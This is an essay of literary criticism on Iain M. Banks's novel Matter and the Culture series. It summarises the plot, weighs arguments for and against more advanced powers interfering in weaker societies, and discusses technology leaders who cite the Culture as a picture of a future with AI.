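# Iain M. Banks's Matter and the ethics of superintelligent intervention

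## The Culture, its Minds and the story of Matter

*Matter* (2008) is a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013). It belongs to the Culture series, nine novels and a collection of shorter fiction that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 and ended with *The Hydrogen Sonata* in 2012. Each book tells a separate story with new characters, but all concern the Culture, a rich interstellar society without money or scarcity, and most are about its dealings with less advanced societies. Banks also wrote mainstream novels under the name Iain Banks.

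### The Culture and its Minds

Banks described the society in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*. Seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture some nine thousand years before the stories take place, when people living on ships and in space habitats formed a loose federation to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. By the time of the novels, it has about thirty trillion people. Hardly any live on planets, and most live on Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity. Each Orbital has room for perhaps fifty billion people. Humans in the Culture usually live for 350 to 400 years. They can switch off pain and change sex at will, and they work only if they want to.

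Superintelligent machines, the Minds, run the ships and the larger habitats. A Mind is to its ship roughly what a brain is to a body, and people in the Culture treat the two as one person. The ships do not need a human crew, and Banks describes the status of humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". An Orbital's controlling machine, often a Mind, sits at the Hub, the central point of the ring. It manages transport and manufacturing and answers the residents' questions. The Culture also has drones, floating machines of about human intelligence, who are citizens like everyone else. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed their own successors. They leave a new machine's character fairly open, but it should want to live and to understand things, and it should enjoy its own thinking.

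The Culture has no legal code and little like a government. Anyone may call a vote on any issue at any time, and everyone affected by the outcome, human or machine, may take part. A Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Manners take the place of laws, so a rude person stops being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to prevent another killing.

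Banks argued that living in space might produce a society like this. On a planet, power depends on territory, and a state can besiege a rebellious district. A ship or habitat must supply nearly all of its own needs and can often move, so the state or corporation that launched it has less control over it. The controlling power could still destroy the rebels' ship, but it would lose whatever the ship might have produced, and Banks thought that a regime that kills a hundred rebels commonly finds two or three hundred more by evening. He allowed that the rulers might win many such contests, but the rebels need to win only once.

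The other half of the argument concerns life on board. Banks supposed that people who depend on each other and on their machinery to stay alive would hold property and treat one another differently from people on a planet, and would keep only casual ties with other ships. He called this "socialism within, anarchy without". It is a novelist's conjecture, and he admitted that the outcome could most easily have been different during the early struggle for independence.

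The essay presents artificial intelligence as a separate force in the making of the Culture. Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and also morally better, because a market cannot distinguish unused material from suffering people. Planning requires intelligence that can set distant aims and work towards them. It also requires citizens to take a constant part in choosing those aims, and he thought real planned economies had always lacked this participation. In the Culture, machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so no human or AI has to do drudgery. The thinking machines at first helped the humans survive in space. Once survival had become easy, the civilization's aims became "moral rather than material". Banks thought that AI was probably inevitable in the human future too, unless humanity destroyed itself first.

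### Contact and Special Circumstances

The Culture's humans live in comfort, and their one unmet need is to feel useful. Banks says most of them meet it vicariously, through the good works of Contact. Contact is the part of the Culture that finds and studies other civilizations and, where it thinks this prudent, deals with them. It is a small part of the Culture, but its largest ships are kilometres long, carry millions of people, and hold everything the Culture knows. Contact prefers to help other societies develop their own potential, and tries not to turn them into miniature Cultures or draw away their most gifted people.

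Special Circumstances (SC) is the Culture's covert branch. Across the series, SC uses blackmail, mercenaries and double agents, and sometimes tries to bring down a government. The novelist Gwyneth Jones, who reviewed *Matter* for Strange Horizons, calls it the Culture's CIA. Some of its recruits fit badly into the contented society they serve. Other citizens reject force entirely. When the Culture's ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, an expansionist religious power, the minority declared itself neutral and broke away as the Peace Faction, much of which never rejoined.

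Readers meet the Culture mostly through people who doubt or oppose it. In 2008 the science fiction site io9 asked Banks why, and he said this made the books interesting and kept them from getting "too preachy". The basic idea, he said, is that the Culture is wonderful, but novels that showed only that would bore people. He wrote about so much fighting for a similar reason. Nearly everything the Culture does over the centuries is peaceful and dull, he said, and the violent exceptions made the most vivid stories.

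### The levels of Sursamen

In *Matter*, the doubters belong to the least advanced societies. Abigail Nussbaum's review, *Matter by Iain M. Banks* (2009), describes the novel as viewing the Culture from below, through people whom more advanced civilizations shepherd and guide. They live inside Sursamen, a Shellworld, an ancient artificial planet made of nested spheres. A vanished species, the Veil, built about four thousand Shellworlds, and another, the Iln, spent millions of years destroying them. Nobody in the novel knows why either species did so. According to The Culture Wiki, 1,332 Shellworlds remain. They are also called Slaughter Worlds, and many would-be settlers died before anyone learned to make the old defences safe.

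Sursamen has sixteen spheres around a core, connected by hollow towers. Small artificial suns light the interior. The Sarl, a humanoid people with a king, artillery and the beginnings of industry, live on the eighth level. Their enemies the Deldeyn, who are also humanoid and about as advanced, live on the ninth, the next level down. A Xinthian, a huge and very old creature that the Sarl worship as the WorldGod, lives in the core.

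Two alien species of similar strength, the Oct and the Aultridia, control the towers and so decide who may pass between levels. They deeply distrust each other. The Oct brought the Sarl to Sursamen and act as their patron, a more advanced civilization with recognised responsibility for a less advanced one. They also claim, without good evidence, to be descended from the Veil. Critics disagree about who looks after the Deldeyn. Jones says it is the Oct, while Martín Alegre (2021), in *The Culture Against Patriarchy*, says it is the Aultridia. The confusion may arise because the Oct are extending their hold over the ninth level during the novel.

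The Nariscene rank above both species and supervise the planet as a whole, though not very attentively. They answer to the Morthanveld, a non-humanoid civilization that matches the Culture in power and has a more restrictive attitude to AI. The Morthanveld and the Culture both belong to the Involved, the most advanced civilizations still active in the galaxy, whom the Sarl call the Optimae. (Some older civilizations have left the physical universe for another form of existence, which Banks calls Subliming.) Banks spoke of the Culture as "sharing the top-most layer" of this arrangement in an interview, *In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* (Wilson, 2008). However, the Culture has no jurisdiction over Sursamen, and its peace with the Morthanveld is uneasy.

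Banks told io9 that the physical idea of the Shellworld came first, and that the part of his brain that looks for symbols seized on it almost at once. He agreed with the interviewer that the book was in some sense about uneven development, a clash of developed and developing worlds on a galactic scale, but added that this was "no big deal". The Sarl have always known that far more advanced aliens surround them, and they believe that what counts is how cunningly you use what you have. Banks thought the less developed might get more out of life because they still have important things to accomplish. He concluded that "being a god is boring", since the Optimae have nothing of substance left to win and can only watch over those beneath them, or meddle.

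### The plot

The prologue is set far from Sursamen. Djan Seriy Anaplian, an SC agent, sits on a ridge with the drone Turminder Xuss and waits for an army with spears and catapults to march past on its way to war. The drone sends out a missile the size of a large knife, trailing invisible wires, which slices through the wagons and siege engines and crops the plumes from the nobles' helmets. It also injures about sixteen men, roughly half of them fatally. The drone wants to kill the king and two dukes who planned the war, but Anaplian refuses several times.

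Anaplian was born a princess of the Sarl. Martín Alegre traces her history from passages scattered through the novel. Her father, King Hausk, let her mother die in childbirth to save the baby because he was convinced it was a boy. He left the girl without a name for a month and then called her Seriy, "fit to marry a prince". Years later an envoy from the Culture, Xide Hyrlis, secretly helped Hausk to modernise his kingdom, although the Morthanveld forbid such help on Sursamen. Hausk felt he owed Hyrlis a debt of honour and offered him one of his children in return. He expected Hyrlis to take a son, but Hyrlis took Anaplian, who was delighted to go and pretended to be reluctant.

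In the Culture she studies history and comes to see her father as a familiar type of strongman. She lives as a man for a year and considers going home to claim the throne, but decides against it. After five years in Contact she accepts an invitation to join SC, which equips her body for combat and powers the new systems with a tiny antimatter reactor inside her skull. She has been away for fifteen years when she learns that her father has died in battle.

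The report is false. Hausk is wounded in a victory over the Deldeyn near the Sarl capital, but his friend and chief adviser, Mertis tyl Loesp, kills him in a derelict factory by pushing a hand into the wound. Prince Ferbin, the heir, sees it through a gap in the floorboards above. Ferbin is a vain young man who fled the battle in terror, and he stays hidden while tyl Loesp tells the dying king that Ferbin is dead and that the younger prince, Oramen, is unlikely to come of age. Tyl Loesp also promises to slaughter the prisoners and invade the ninth level with every cruelty, in the king's name.

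Tyl Loesp becomes regent. Ferbin, who has no power base to oppose him, leaves Sursamen with his servant, Choubris Holse, to look for help. A Nariscene leader turns him down in a speech about protecting the Sarl from interference. Jackson (2008) quotes the speech at length in a review also titled *Matter*. A Morthanveld official also refuses, and will not even send Oramen a warning. Ferbin also seeks out Hyrlis, who has left SC and now stages wars for the Nariscene to watch. He eventually finds his half-sister. At home, Oramen trusts the regent for a long time and begins to suspect him only when people try to kill Oramen himself.

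Anaplian at first means only to pay her respects. Because she must cross Morthanveld space, her mentor Jerle Batra, a man who has moved his mind into a small round bush, has SC switch off most of her weapons. "You're gelding me," she tells him. But SC has suspicions about the Oct, and while she is on her way it turns her journey into a secret mission and lets her restore most of what she gave up. But when she announces that she will arrest tyl Loesp, Batra reminds her that she is one citizen and that the Culture's foreign policy is not hers to make. She travels on with Ferbin, Holse, the drone and an old warship, the *Liveware Problem*, which has no formal ties to SC. The ship's Mind also sends an avatar, a humanlike body under its control.

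The Oct have meanwhile helped tyl Loesp conquer the ninth level, for reasons he cannot work out. They want the Nameless City, a buried metropolis that a huge waterfall is slowly uncovering. The Sarl dig there for them and bring up an object that the Oct take for one of their Veil ancestors, but it is actually an Iln machine. When it wakes, it thanks its rescuers and sets off a small nuclear explosion, which kills Oramen, tyl Loesp and everyone else nearby. It then heads for the core, intending to kill the WorldGod and blow Sursamen apart with antimatter.

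Anaplian's party follows it down. The Morthanveld had secretly stationed a warship and a dozen smaller craft in the core as a precaution, and the Iln machine has taken control of them all. The *Liveware Problem* destroys most of the small craft and then rams the warship, destroying itself. The avatar dies destroying another craft. When the survivors reach the machine, it tells them that the Veil built the Shellworlds to imprison the whole galaxy inside a field, and it calls itself a liberator. Anaplian does not believe it, and the novel never establishes whether the story is true. Ferbin lets the machine kill him so that it will think the humans harmless and let his sister come closer. It tears her open as well, but she stays conscious long enough to detonate the antimatter in her skull, which destroys the machine and saves Sursamen. SC can grow a new body for a dead agent and restore the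 memories stored before her death, but the novel never shows whether it does so for Anaplian.

Only Holse comes back from the core. In an epilogue that Banks placed after eighteen pages of appendix, Holse returns to his family about a year later, accompanied by another avatar of the lost ship. The Sarl no longer have a king, and Holse tells his wife that he plans to stand for First Minister in the coming elections, with the Culture's secret backing.

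## Whether the strong should interfere: the arguments in Matter

In their dealings with the Sarl, SC interferes when it believes it can show that interference helps, the Morthanveld forbid interference, and the Oct interfere for their own gain. Characters in the novel argue openly for SC's policy and for the Morthanveld's, but nobody defends the Oct's, so the reader has to supply the case for it.

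### The statistical defence

During her journey Anaplian meets a member of the Peace Faction, the pacifists who broke with the Culture over the Idiran War. He tells her that his people are the real Culture, that SC is its "cancerous offspring", and that she ought to be ashamed. In the reply Martín Alegre quotes, she says that she is "constantly" ashamed, but that SC can prove that the interfering and the dirty tricks work: "Salvation is in statistics."

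Banks meant this defence seriously. In an interview with Roberts (2014), he recalled that he first invented the Culture as an employer for Zakalwe, the warrior hero of *Use of Weapons*, whom he wanted on the side of the good guys. He said that from the start the Culture needed proof, not just its own word, that its interference usually did good, even when uninvited. He told Wilson that the Culture never falsifies the figures, and that because it knows interference works, it would be wrong to do nothing. That last step gives the defence its force, because if the evidence is good, leaving people alone also has victims, and whoever chooses to do so is responsible for them.

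An invented example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose an intervention has an 80% chance of preventing 1,000,000 deaths and a 20% chance of causing 500,000. The expected saving is

0.8 × 1,000,000 − 0.2 × 500,000 = 700,000 lives.

A power that acts in ten such cases can expect eight successes and two failures, preventing eight million deaths and causing one million. There is only about an 11% chance that all ten go well, so an occasional failure is no evidence against the policy. On average, the policy prevents more deaths than it causes as long as the chance of success is better than one in three.

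But nobody in the example has asked the people concerned. They might accept the gamble, or they might prefer their own bad government to a good one that strangers chose for them. The 500,000 who die if it fails may also be different people from the million who were in danger. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and anyone who thinks it is more than eight times as bad would reject this intervention. The intervening power risks very little, since an SC agent who dies can expect a new body.

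The example also counts only deaths. An intervention might free people from a caste system or take away their independence, and somebody has to decide how much each matters. In the novels, the Culture decides this and also keeps the records. Banks joked in a 2011 interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*, that if you question its interference, the Culture will inundate you with "impeccably controlled" statistics. He added that it "claims" to have become very good at interfering.

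The million deaths prevented is the hardest figure to check, because nobody can count deaths that never happened. If the true figure were below 125,000, the same intervention would do more harm than good. A society has only one history, so the Culture must compare it with others or with a model. After the Idiran War, the Culture needed several centuries and a good deal of modelling to show that fewer people had died in the war than would have died from continued Idiran expansion. *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, recounts that in the novella *The State of the Art* the Culture considers changing the course of history on Earth but finally leaves the planet alone as a control experiment. A control group improves the statistics, but it also means that billions of people go without help they might have had, and they have not agreed to that either.

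### The failure on Chel

Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), published eight years before *Matter*, describes an intervention that went wrong. The Culture tries to end the Chelgrians' caste system, which has lasted for thousands of years, by manipulating their politics until a low-caste candidate wins high office and begins reforms. The lower castes gain control of the army and take revenge on those above them in a short civil war, which ends only after the Culture admits its part. Nussbaum's 2013 review, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks*, gives the death toll as five billion.

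That figure fits the rest of the plot. Some Chelgrians who have Sublimed now control their people's afterlife and refuse to admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. The agent who sets out to cause those deaths expects to kill about a tenth of an Orbital's population, and an Orbital has room for some fifty billion people.

Roberts asked Banks whether the Chel disaster showed that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks said no, because even with good statistics and good intentions, interventions will sometimes fail. He said the Culture feeds the failure back into its figures, which makes later interventions more cautious. He also called the disaster nearly unique.

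He is right that one failure cannot refute a claim about averages, but a good record is weak evidence about very rare disasters. If each intervention in the invented example also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of another Chel, with five billion dead, the expected saving would fall from 700,000 lives to 200,000. A power that carried out 5,000 interventions would still, more likely than not, never see such a disaster. It would then sincerely believe that it was saving an average of 700,000 lives each time.

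Nussbaum thinks Chel is too easy a test, because anyone can condemn an intervention that accidentally kills billions. She would rather ask whether the Culture may intervene even when everything goes to plan, since the other society might have found its own way to freedom, perhaps one that did not match all of the Culture's values. She doubts that the Chelgrians would have done so, with their caste system enforced from heaven, and she finds the Culture's plan childishly crude. Besides the deaths, she considers a harm that one of the Chelgrian characters points out: because they can blame the Culture for the war, the Chelgrians never have to examine their own behaviour.

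### Leaving others alone

The Peace Faction and the Morthanveld support similar rules against interference for different reasons. The Peace Faction argues that a society that hates violence should not employ people to carry it out, and that SC's methods make every Culture citizen look guilty. The Morthanveld are a great power with clients to supervise, and a flat ban is easier for them to enforce. Anyone who interferes can claim to mean well, but under a ban the Morthanveld need to establish only whether someone interfered, which is much easier than establishing their motives.

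Distance also strengthens the case against interfering. When Ferbin asks the Morthanveld official for help, he says he would have expected the murder of an honourable king to move any creature, however far removed from the Sarl. Nussbaum observes in *Matter by Iain M. Banks* that this sounds less persuasive the further Ferbin travels from home. Hausk, the murdered king, lived by conquest and caused many deaths himself. It is hard to see why an outside power should answer Ferbin's plea when doing so would put a conqueror's son on the throne.

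But Ferbin also asks for something much smaller, a warning to his brother, and the official refuses that too, though it would have forced nothing on anyone. The ban also doesn't leave the Sarl to themselves. The Oct brought them to Sursamen and are already helping tyl Loesp, and the Nariscene, who are supposed to be watching, have missed it. In practice, the official's refusal lets the Oct interfere unopposed. There is also some evidence that interference can help. Hyrlis broke the ban when he helped Hausk modernise his army, and Nussbaum notes that this made the Sarl more equal, because skill began to count for more than noble birth.

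### Interfering for one's own ends

The best case for the Oct is that they offer a trade. Tyl Loesp gets his conquest, and the Oct get an army of diggers. He knows they have some purpose of their own and takes their help anyway. A selfish patron at least wants something, so the client can bargain with it, and it has no interest in changing how the client lives. Such a trade suits the Sarl faith in cunning that Banks described to io9.

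The Sarl's bargain with the Oct is a poor one, though, because the Oct have not told them why they want the Nameless City, so the Sarl cannot judge its value. The Oct are also wrong about what lies there. The Deldeyn, whose country the two partners invade, have no part in the deal.

The Nariscene have even less excuse, since they want Hyrlis's wars only as entertainment. According to Jones in Strange Horizons, Hyrlis tells Ferbin and Holse that such wars are not real conflicts. He says people like him manufacture them for spectators at a safe distance, whom he considers far beneath him.

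The Culture also benefits from interfering, because its citizens need to feel useful. Banks admitted to Roberts that at its worst the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers. He thought this was still better than nothing, and pointed out that the lady may share the blame for the villagers' poverty, while the Culture did not cause the suffering it tries to relieve. Nussbaum is harsher in her review of *Look to Windward*, where she reads the Culture's humans as treating interference much like their dangerous sports, as a way to give their lives some flavour.

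Wanting people to be better off is still very different from wanting to watch them die. But someone who needs to feel needed is not the best judge of whether others need help. That makes it more important for someone outside the Culture to be able to check its statistics, and in the novels it isn't clear that anyone can.

### Who may decide

Anaplian's quarrel with Batra over arresting tyl Loesp is about who makes the Culture's foreign policy. She had assumed that arresting him was "entirely my right and duty", but Batra denies that the decision belongs to any one citizen.

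Both have a point. The Culture has hardly any government, so if foreign policy does not belong to its citizens, it is unclear whose it is. Citizens voted on whether to fight the Idirans. Anaplian also knows the Sarl from the inside. Martín Alegre describes her irritation with the smugger Minds, who regard the Culture as the final stage of every civilization and have never lived in any of the societies they hope to improve. But having a vote does not entitle a citizen to act for everyone else. If her arrest of a regent offended the Morthanveld, the whole Culture would have to live with the consequences. There is also good reason not to let her judge the case, because she is the murdered man's daughter.

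But Batra does not propose a vote either. SC works in secret and wants to be able to deny what its agents do, and citizens cannot vote on an operation they have never heard of. His argument shows that Anaplian should not decide alone, but it does not give SC any more right to decide. Martín Alegre sees a paradox in her position, since she acts on SC's behalf but may not act on her own. Nobody in the conversation suggests consulting the Sarl. Within the Culture, everyone affected by a decision may vote on it, but that principle evidently does not extend to outsiders affected by its foreign policy.

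### Hyrlis and the simulated world

The novel takes its title from a speech by Hyrlis, who argues that the universe is not a computer simulation. If it were, he reasons, its makers would be responsible for all the war, disease and slow death in it, and beings capable of simulating us would not be so cruel. He concludes that we are lucky enough to be "encoded in matter itself". In a discussion of the book at Vector, a British science fiction journal, one reader picked out this scene and the meeting with the Peace Faction as the keys to what Banks was saying.

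Hyrlis reverses the problem of evil, in which theologians ask how a good God could allow suffering. He assumes that any maker would be good, and concludes from the suffering that there is no maker.

Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, starts from nearly the same assumption, that a civilization with very advanced technology is also likely to be morally advanced and would care about the beings it simulates. Gualeni grants that sadistic makers are possible but leaves them out, as a sterile and hopeless explanation of our suffering. But the article does not reach Hyrlis's conclusion, because good makers might have run our world as their first simulation with conscious beings, before they knew how it would turn out. They might have thought that what they learned would do enough good to justify the suffering, or left the machine running by mistake.

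The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper set out the modern simulation argument, considered the possibility that advanced civilizations all prohibit such simulations because of the suffering in them. Gualeni reports that Bostrom was not persuaded, because he did not think it clear that creating a human race is immoral. The online essay *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* draws the opposite conclusion to Hyrlis's, treating the world's suffering as a reason to worry that our simulators are evil.

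Hyrlis is an odd person to believe that advanced beings are kind, because he stages real deaths for the Nariscene, who are advanced enough to supervise an entire planet. He could answer that the Nariscene are still far less advanced than anyone able to simulate a universe. His claim would then be about beings he has never observed, and the Nariscene's behavior would still be evidence against it.

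Banks supplied more counterexamples in later books. *Surface Detail* (2010) has digital hells. A passage from *The Hydrogen Sonata*, which a reader posted online as *Relevant excerpt from Ian Banks new Culture novel, The Hydrogen Sonata*, explains why switching off a simulation full of thinking creatures amounts to genocide. It adds that some civilizations breed whole galaxies of living beings and destroy them, sometimes apparently for fun.

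Anyone who trusts a stronger civilization to intervene simply because it is more advanced makes the same mistake as Hyrlis. Banks avoided this by requiring the Culture to prove its case, which is one reason it matters so much who checks the proof.

### The charge of imperialism

Several critics think the Culture is an empire, whatever Banks called it. Martín Alegre collects some of their arguments. Sherryl Vint compares the Culture's imperialism, guided by its Minds, with an American capitalist imperialism guided by the "needs" of corporations. Farah Mendlesohn calls SC the Culture's KGB. She finds the Culture decadent in the manner of the late Soviet Union, "complacent within, adventurist without", and blames this more on its foreign policy than on its pleasures. Patricia Kerslake, whom Norman discusses at length, worries that the Culture hardly needs force, because its life is so attractive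 that other societies will give up their own identities to join it.

Banks rejected the word "empire" for the Culture. In an interview that Norman quotes, he said that an empire conquers and exploits, and that if you stretch the term to cover the Culture you "might as well call it an agrarian commune". Martín Alegre quotes him defending the Culture's motives. He said it "isn't after anything, save some peace of mind", and that it cares about the interests of the people it interferes with, unlike a power acting for the shareholders of Halliburton or Standard Oil.

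Norman sides with Banks, citing evidence from the novels. An empire has a centre that dominates a periphery, and the Culture has no centre. It occupies only about 5% of each region of the galaxy. It did not absorb the Idirans after defeating them. A few joined, but many went into exile or set up independent habitats, which the Culture monitored. Norman also argues that the Culture suppresses practices such as slavery and genocide but leaves the rest of a society's way of life alone.

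This answers the charge of exploitation well, but it is less effective against another of Vint's complaints, which Norman also quotes, that the Culture thinks of good works as making sure others move towards "the enlightened standard they represent". A power can take nothing from people and still decide their future for them. Whether those people had any say in it seems more important than whether to call it an empire.

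### The ending, and Anaplian's choice

Nussbaum objects most to how the novel ends. For about five hundred pages Banks raises doubts about the Culture's right to meddle, and then a monster appears and the Culture's agents die stopping it. Readers end up on the Culture's side "because its representatives beat the evil alien", without having decided whether its interference is right. She does not entirely disagree with the conclusion, but she finds the way Banks reaches it dishonest. A reviewer at Vector complained that the monster came from nowhere.

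The monster has more to do with the argument than this suggests, since the Oct woke it by using the Sarl for their own ends while the Oct's supervisors paid no attention. Still, Nussbaum is right about the decision, because almost nobody, even a firm opponent of interference, would object to stopping a machine that is about to blow up an inhabited planet. The doubtful intervention comes afterwards, when the Culture secretly backs Holse's campaign for office, and Banks gives that only a short epilogue. Martín Alegre even wonders whether the ship's Mind knew about the Iln machine beforehand and saw that the crisis might give the Culture control of Sursamen, though she allows that this may be a paranoid reading.

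Nussbaum also thinks the Culture is too close to infallible to tell us much about real powers. This is a serious problem for the statistical defence. The Culture's figures are sound because Banks decided they are, and no actual government can offer that guarantee. The novels can show what would follow if a power had honest and reliable proof that its interventions helped, but they are not evidence that any power could get such proof.

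Jones worries about what the books do to their readers. Space opera, she writes, tends to put the reader "back at the chateau with the generals", where enormous casualties seem acceptable and failed interventions remain worthwhile "statistically, in the long run". She had expected Banks to correct for this in 2008, after years of real wars, and was surprised that he showed the Peace Faction as losers and had everything turn out fine. But she also suspected that parts of the book were a joke at the expense of readers who enjoy such things. The prologue supports her suspicion a little, since Banks describes the drone's attack as a neat display of skill and then reports that it has killed about eight men.

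Martín Alegre argues that these critics have overlooked Anaplian herself. She reads Anaplian as a woman who follows her own ethics, rather than those of the Sarl or the Culture, and who joins SC to do for others what the Culture did for her. On this reading, Anaplian's shame is part of her honesty, because she knows what SC does, and she does not excuse herself. This account of her character is attractive, but an agent can be honest and still be wrong about a policy.

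Anaplian's own history may be the better argument for interference. Her father ordered her to go with Hyrlis, but Hyrlis insisted that the choice was hers, and she badly wanted to leave. He therefore had the consent of the person who would bear the consequences, which the statistical defence lacks. But he had it from only one princess. As Martín Alegre points out, he made no attempt to win equal rights for the other women of the Sarl, and Anaplian never thinks of going home to free them.

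## The Culture as a goal for artificial intelligence

The characters in *Matter* argue about what the Culture does to outsiders, but people who build AI are more interested in how the Culture's own citizens live. Several heads of technology companies have praised the Culture as a picture of where AI might lead.

### Who cites the Culture

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, describes the good that powerful AI might do within five to ten years, from defeating most diseases to strengthening democracy. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He ends with *The Player of Games* (1988), in which a player from the Culture travels to Azad, a militaristic empire that chooses its leaders through a game so complex that people play it according to their politics. The visitor beats the emperor. Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy"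 and describes its principles as "not unlike" those of his essay.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has praised the Culture series since at least 2018. The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote him calling it "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at about the human level in all areas. He singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*. In 2025 he predicted "an era of radical abundance" if everything goes well, as Fortune (2025) reported. But in a July 2026 post that Reece (2026) quotes, he asked what economic models would help everyone thrive after scarcity, and what values people would want to live by.

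In June 2018, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Tobias Carroll quotes the line with some disbelief in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. Musk has named SpaceX craft after Culture ships and his family office after the novel *Excession*.

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk called the Culture books the "best envisioning of an AI future" he had read. He predicted that AI would surpass the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that by 2036 robots would produce so much that money would not matter. Work would be optional, like growing your own vegetables when the shop sells better ones. He doubted that humans would still be in charge, since nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge of humans. His interviewer, Zanny Minton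 Beddoes, had started reading *Excession* because of him. She did not find its future appealing because she thought its humans lacked agency, but Musk replied that they have it "in their small way".

Among other technology leaders, Jeff Bezos calls Banks a personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg picked *The Player of Games* for his reading list in 2015. Boucher and McAvan find these men naming *The Player of Games*, *Excession* and *Consider Phlebas*, but not *Matter*, which people in AI seldom cite. That is a pity, because *Matter* is the Culture novel that gives the most space to people who live under far stronger powers and have no share in their abundance.

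### What the novels offer

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition doesn't cover how people would live once such systems exist. Amodei admits that nobody has done a good job of imagining the economy that would follow. He mentions a large universal basic income and an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to humans, but expects problems with every option.

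The best argument for the Culture as a goal is that Banks imagined it in enough detail for people to debate it, including how humans spend their time and how they get on with machines far cleverer than they are.

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath thinks Banks was unusual among science fiction writers in working out how technology would change institutions. Frank Herbert's *Dune* gives feudal houses energy weapons, although a feudal society could never have produced them. Banks, by contrast, saw that slap-drones would make a criminal justice system unnecessary and so remove one of the state's main functions.

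The Culture's faults are easy to see, and readers may well dislike some of them, such as lifelong supervision by a drone. In *cultural critique commencing*, a November 2026 post, the critic Paul Graham Raven observes that few utopias show readers so much of their "ragged edges and underbellies". A goal with visible faults is easier to improve than a promise of general benefit. One reader who praised Heath's essay accepted that the Culture has serious problems but still thought humanity would be very lucky to end up with anything as decent.

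The novels are much less helpful on how to reach such a society. Minton Beddoes was willing to suppose that humanity might end up in the Culture, but told Musk she was "concerned about the road". He agreed that it would be bumpy and suggested that the Treasury send people cheques. His route relies on companies that he controls, at least until AI is clever enough to take charge of them, whereas Banks's founders of the Culture moved into space to escape states and companies.

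### Why the Culture wins

Amodei's explanation of the Culture's success begins with moral intuitions that are hard to dispute. Children should not die of a disease that we can prevent. From there, it is easy to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and then that people should band together to provide it. Few people deny that someone who hurts others unnecessarily should be punished, and it is then easy to argue that the same rules for punishment should apply to everyone. People also feel that they should run their own lives.

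Each of these decisions is small and tends to bring people onto the same side. Amodei thinks they accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often don't. He argues that people who follow them to their conclusion end up with democracy, consistent laws and the ideals of the Enlightenment. He thinks humanity was already moving that way, though perhaps not inevitably, and that AI could speed this up.

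This is a good account of why people might come to agree, but a government can keep its military power even after losing the argument. By Amodei's own account, the values need a good deal of help to prevail. Earlier in the essay, he sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, and to offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy.

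They get help in *The Player of Games* too. Boucher and McAvan point out that the Culture's machines manipulate their player into the contest, and that the emperor dies when a Culture drone reflects a shot back. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, complains that Banks's villains are cartoonish "Space Nazis". If he is right about the empire of Azad, beating it shows little, because Banks designed it to deserve defeat. The Morthanveld in *Matter* would be a harder test, because their policy is defensible and nothing in the novel suggests that the Culture's values will win them over.

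Heath agrees that the Culture wins, but for a less flattering reason. He argues that for most of history, a culture spread because it supported strong institutions. Roman culture sustained an empire, and Han culture a vast bureaucracy. Modern societies have nearly all adopted a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so their cultures differ less in how well they make a society work. A culture's success increasingly depends on how contagious it is. Heath borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture that gets itself copied. Some memes, such as cooking with fire, spread because they are useful, while others, such as chain letters, spread without doing their readers any good.

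Heath then imagines this trend continuing for another three or four hundred years, until technology has solved every practical problem. A culture no longer has to keep anyone fed or safe, so the one that most appeals to people takes over. Much of the Culture's appeal is parties, sex and drugs. It also has Contact, which changes other societies to suit the Culture's values and gives the Culture's citizens a sense of purpose. Heath says the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself", and he compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb everyone they meet. Its citizens sincerely believe they are doing the right thing, which he thinks makes them better at spreading the Culture.

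The obvious reply is that Contact interferes to reduce suffering and tries not to create miniature Cultures. The Culture left Earth alone and did not absorb the defeated Idirans, whereas a society whose only purpose was to copy itself would have wanted to absorb both. Heath could say that restraint makes the Culture more attractive in the long run, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against his theory. A commenter on the essay objects that by this standard every society is the Borg.

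Heath has better evidence about machines. He quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects the Culture of believing "that every civilization should be run by its machines" and who adds that fewer people want that. Contact might both relieve a great deal of suffering and spread this belief.

Even if Heath is wrong about Contact's purpose, his argument weakens one part of Amodei's. A culture can win because it is attractive, so winning alone does not show that it is good. Anyone who wants AI to bring about something like the Culture has to defend its values directly. Amodei's chain of moral steps defends them fairly well, and is more convincing as a defence than as a prediction that those values will prevail.

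### A socialist and his billionaire readers

When Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that Banks was a socialist, Musk said he was "not sure" he would entirely agree. Musk is wrong, since Banks argued for a planned economy in his essay on the Culture and, as Ferguson recalls, came out in support of the Scottish Socialist Party in 2002. Banks also said that, unless he had badly misunderstood American libertarianism, he pretty much despised it. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* quotes this remark while defending Musk and Bezos as readers of Banks.

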